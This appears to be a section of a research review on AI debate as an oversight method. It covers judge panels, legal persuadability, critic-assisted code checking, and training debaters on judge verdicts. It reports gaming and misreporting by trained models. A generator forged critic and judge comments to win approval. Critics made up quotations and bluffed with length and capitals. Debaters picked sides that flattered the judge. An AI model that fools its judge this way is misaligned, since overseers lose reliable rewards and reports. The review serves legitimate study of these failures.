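In panels of three Claude judges, those in the minority after the debate switched sides during discussion 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent. The majority in this design was right only about half the time, so without a consensus rule average accuracy barely changed, from 50.5 per cent before the discussion to 50.0 per cent after.

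Requiring panels to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, but the scoring may explain much of this drop, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that reached no agreement as wrong. About 16 panels failed to agree, and the drop amounts to only 19 panels.

Adding more copies of the same judge didn't clearly help. When four of seven Claude judges had a false belief, their majority vote after the debate was right only 21 per cent of the time. Voudouris and colleagues had warned that a vote would preserve this kind of shared error.

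Panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic personas did better. Their accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per cent during discussion, while that of panels of seven Claude judges fell from 51 to 48. This may be partly because more members of the mixed panels were right before the discussion began, so following the majority more often led to the right answer. But minorities with the right answer were also less likely to give it up. In mixed panels of seven, 11 per cent of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while 28 per cent of those with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In the Claude panels these figures were 17 and 9 per cent. Since the mixed panels differed in both models and personas, the experiment can't show which kind of variety mattered.

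### Content, style and the judge's own leanings

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues looked at the debaters' beliefs, using the 145 questions with stable answers and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The debaters won more often when they argued for the position they had previously endorsed. Yet when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, it rated the arguments against the debater's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

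The researchers take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. But the judge may already have agreed with the debaters. The researchers told it to stay objective, but that doesn't remove its leanings, and language models often share moral preferences. Having every debater argue both positions is fair to the debaters, but one position may still be easier to defend. Asking the judge for its own answer before each debate would help show how much of the advantage came from the argument.

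Before some debates, the researchers told a model debater about a judge whose character clashed with the debater's own view, then let the debater choose a side. The debaters tended to choose the side that the judge would favour. A debater that can do this may win without refuting anything or changing the judge's belief.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study the same problem in law. They describe a good judge as open to argument but not deciding cases by the skill of the advocates. Their test uses 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge dissented. Several models of differing ability write arguments for each side, and other models decide the cases. The facts and the law stay the same when a stronger advocate replaces a weaker one, so they can't explain a change in the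 judge's verdict.

A stronger advocate might win by finding better legal points or by expressing the same points more skilfully, so Suttle and Lillis examine legal content and rhetorical form separately. They also reason that a model has probably learned more American law than Irish law. If this knowledge makes its view more stable, the model should be harder to persuade in American cases. If it is easier to persuade in those cases, it may be responding to legal content it can recognise. These comparisons cannot show whether persuasion made a verdict more accurate, because expert judges disagreed about every case.

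Prior research found that judges' apparent persuadability depends on whether one advocate speaks alone or two compete. Claude's different behaviour in consultancy and debate is consistent with this. Testing whether one speaker can persuade a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model as a debate judge.

### When the judge can check the refutation

Debate helps model judges most clearly on tasks where they can check an objection themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses programming problems and visual logic puzzles, which the judge can see. The critic decides whether to agree with the proposed solution, so no debater has to defend an assigned answer. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the solution defends it without a critic.

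The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines precision P (the share of the judge's labels for that group that are right) and recall R (the share of the group it finds) as 2PR/(P + R). If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 70 per cent accurate. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions but 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. Macro-F1 is therefore useful for training, where approving bad answers does the most harm.

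The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of their written reasoning.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked without a critic | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
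| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, so the exact gains aren't very reliable, but the difference between the pairs is large. In the three that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Because none of the five pairs met just one of these conditions, the results don't show whether one would have been enough.

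Where debate helped, it mostly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. For example, a critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. In the coding tasks, a second model defending its own answer didn't provide the same benefit.

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that benefited, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges of full debates 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In the passport example, Bob's failure to reply mattered because the judge couldn't assess Alice's objection independently. But a judge that can confirm a bug has much less need to hear whether the programmer has an answer.

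It is less clear whether the critic's reasons changed the verdict or its disagreement alone was enough. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. The judge could have reached that score by testing each objection or by copying the critic's position. The high rates of checking favour the first explanation, but a model can also write out a derivation for a conclusion it has already adopted. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving some judges only the word "disagree" and others a sound verdict with faulty reasons. A judge that copies is only as reliable as its critic, so it would be misled if training taught the critic to raise false objections.

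## What debaters learn when they are trained to win verdicts

A judge who ignores a sound refutation in a single debate gives one wrong verdict. In training, that verdict also rewards the debater, making it slightly more likely to repeat whatever won. After enough of these rewards, the debater may stop offering the refutation at all. There may also be no opponent to object after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, for example, keep only the debater's opening answer at that point.

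### What a verdict pays for

Suppose a judge is confident of a wrong answer, and one debater refutes it while the other defends it. In the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, such judges ended up with the right answer one time in three. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the honest debater gets an average of 0.33 per debate, and the debater who defends the judge's view gets 0.67.

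A debater in training tries both honesty and flattery, and shifts toward whichever earns more reward. In a simple model, each update multiplies the probability of an approach by e^(ηr), where r is its average reward and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, a debater that starts out flattering the judge half the time will do so about 97 per cent of the time after 100 updates, even though honest debating wins a third of the time. Training with this judge would favour honesty only if the refutation changed the verdict more than half the time.

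About 70 per cent of the confident judges in the COVID-19 debates started with the right answer, and 87 per cent of those kept it. A debater who always argued for the truth would win about 71 per cent of debates before confident judges, while one who always argued for the judge's initial answer would win about 81 per cent. The second debater would have to guess that answer, which is easy if most judges share the same mistake. These figures come from untrained debaters with assigned sides, so they illustrate the incentive but don't predict the result of training.

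Now suppose the judge must decide by the record, ruling against any answer that faces an unanswered objection. The honest debater proposes the right answer, and the opponent looks for a false objection that the honest debater can't answer. The table shows the honest debater's average reward. The first row uses the COVID-19 figures, and the other two use invented ones.

| How the judge decides | Judge confident and wrong | Judge confident and right | All confident judges |
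|---|---|---|---|
| By belief | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| By the record, if the honest debater can answer 90% of the objections | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| By the record, if the honest debater can answer 36% of the objections | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Deciding by the record removes the reward for flattery, and it rewards honesty more if the honest debater can answer more than about 71 per cent of the objections. The 36 per cent in the last row comes from the earlier example of a debater who tests twenty false arguments in advance.

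The rule also requires the judge to ignore what they know. The judge from the passport office would have to reward Alice's objection, and training would make Alice more likely to raise it again.

### Training with and without a critic

In the fullest test so far, Brown-Cohen and Kenton told the judge to decide by whether it believed a solution's final answer was correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the rewards instead of people. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. When the signal is a judge's verdict, this is called judge hacking.

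One model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained to play two roles. As the generator, it wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and as the critic, it wrote a short critique of a solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

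The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the final answer in six of those votes, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
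|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 points, which closed 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton care more about what happened after the peak. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that stays accurate is more useful than one that has to be stopped before it declines.

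They measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are always right and about 0 if they are no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for incorrect ones. An invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, shows why the reward alone is misleading:

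| | Early in training | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The generator in this example solved no extra problems. In the real baseline, the MCC fell steadily, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer.

### How the generator fooled the judge

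Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary says that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for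 letter 9, and the total is 704.

The judge accepted an answer in which the generator had written "Bob can't find flaws." Bob was the critic's name, but the baseline had no critic, so the generator had invented an opponent who failed to find a flaw.

A trick like this works on any problem, unlike a mathematical technique, which works only on some. That may explain why, when Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained on a fifth of the problems, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems almost as well as before, but learning from correct answers carried over much less well.

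With a critic present, the generator didn't develop the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts. Some of the critiques were real refutations. In one debate, the generator claimed to have found the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic replied that this value was impossible because it required a cubic equation to have three positive roots, and the equation had only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against the generator.

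The comparison has some weaknesses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton ran the baseline three times, debate four times and training on correct answers once. They also gave the debate runs a learning rate a quarter as large and used only half of each batch for the generator's solutions, so slower learning could explain some of the delay in hacking. They estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

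### When the critic hacks the judge

The critic is also rewarded based on the verdict. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in preliminary runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. For their main results, they penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some such way. But a word limit can also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

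Even with the limit, the critic disputed the wording of problems, used bold type and capitals, and argued that the judge had to rule against the generator. When its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. The reward also overrode an instruction for the generator to give convincing wrong answers. Training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

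Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible, whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie as long as the generator's opening answers improve. This standard is much weaker than requiring the judge to believe the right things for the right reasons.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose there too, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had the last word, it sometimes agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then denounced it once the generator could no longer reply.

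The generator improved under a judge like this because training depends on which attempts receive more reward than others, not on the absolute amount. If the judge rejects 80 per cent of correct solutions and 95 per cent of incorrect ones, a correct solution still receives an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.05 for an incorrect one. The confident judge in the COVID-19 illustration accepts more right answers, at 33 per cent, but trains the debater in the wrong direction because the wrong answer receives a reward of 0.67.

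The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why hacking got worse in only one of them. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve from the start. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) to handicap it. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so bluffing would be its main way to win.

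Changing the protocol may not remove the problem. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a very small model on prover-estimator debate and report that it learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Because the model was so small, this is weak evidence about how larger ones would behave.

### Weaker judges and an extra round

Brown-Cohen and Kenton then weakened their judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The baseline generator hacked this judge faster than the stronger one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and giving the generator a rebuttal slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what the stronger judge and a critic had achieved. The stronger judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, since its verdicts had already held up.

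The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy results. Facing the weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the generator's solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations of their own, yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with rebuttals than without them. A rebuttal at least lets the generator say that it never wrote the line the critic quoted.

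Brown-Cohen and Kenton state that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether hacking depends on the gap between the two or only on the quality of the judge. The study used small models, school-level mathematics and no critic. In most pairings the judge was at least as large as the model it judged, but this didn't prevent hacking. One judge was six times the size of the model in training, yet the share of answers it accepted rose from 57 to 91 per cent while the share of correct answers fell from 33 to 25 per cent.

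Across twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69). The size of the gap was a weaker predictor, but twelve pairings were too few for Wang to separate the two explanations. The best judge in the main comparison still accepted a solution that got every earlier step right but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A critic could have refuted it by giving the correct sum, 41.

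### Whether refutation did the work

An earlier training experiment found that debate helped for reasons that had little to do with refutation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate against copies of itself, and rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in its assigned side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies.

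Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 per cent, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. Training also raised the rate at which consultants convinced the judge, from 36 to 50 per cent, but judge accuracy did not improve.

To find out what made debate better than consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues added two conditions in between:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
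|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, without either replying to the other. The other two may not come from the replies either, since the debaters and consultants were trained differently. Judges were also just as accurate after debates with one speech per side, where no replies were possible. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the judge wasn't using the refutations.

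By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants mostly repeated their earlier quotations. The debaters' win rates also carried over almost perfectly to a different judge (a correlation of 0.98), compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge. Training on verdicts can therefore reward good evidence even when refutation has little effect. But the judge had no prior opinion about the stories, so the debaters could not win by telling it what it already believed.

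Brown-Cohen and Kenton came closer to measuring whether a judge resists the truth when the critic knows it. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time with rewards based on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

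That result may have a cause other than stubbornness, because a critic can know that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the error, like the honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics trials. The experiment would be a better test of stubbornness if it included only solutions whose error the critic had correctly located.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques from a model and selecting the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On programming and formal proof problems, selecting solutions with no critic made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic without selecting its critiques countered this, and selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable further difference. The study covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small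 benefit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton found the opposite in preliminary runs, where a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the generator. An ordinary critic might be enough against solutions selected from what a model already writes, but fall behind a generator that keeps learning new tricks in training.

### Human judges and questions without checkable answers

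None of these experiments trained debaters on live verdicts from people. Arnesen and colleagues came closest by using a judge trained to imitate human verdicts, but a debater that exploits such a judge may be exploiting flaws in the imitation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect models to do most of the judging anyway, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

Debaters would have the same incentive to win by whatever works with human judges, though the methods would differ. Few people would accept a solution because it contained a forged note from the critic. But length worked on the model judge, and the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it can sway people too, so a word limit would probably be sensible with human judges as well.

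The results on accuracy are harder to transfer to contested questions. A judge that can solve two thirds of the mathematics problems itself will tend to favour correct solutions even if it ignores the critic. It also has no political or personal stake in the answers. On a contested question, most judges may be confident of the same wrong answer, and a critic that refutes it may still lose most of its debates. Adding a critic would then do little to stop training from reinforcing the error.

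Developers also couldn't see this happening without correct answers to check against. They would notice a critic that won nearly every debate, as the unrestricted one did, but an even split between generator and critic could mean either honest solutions and fair criticism or two equally good manipulators. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the correct answers. This would reveal errors that only the weaker judge makes, but not errors that both models share.

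Carro and colleagues used a judge with a false belief but did not train the debaters. Researchers could first study the problem by training debaters against such a judge on questions with known answers. If refutations change the judge's verdict less than half the time, the generator's accuracy on those questions should fall during training, even with an honest critic.
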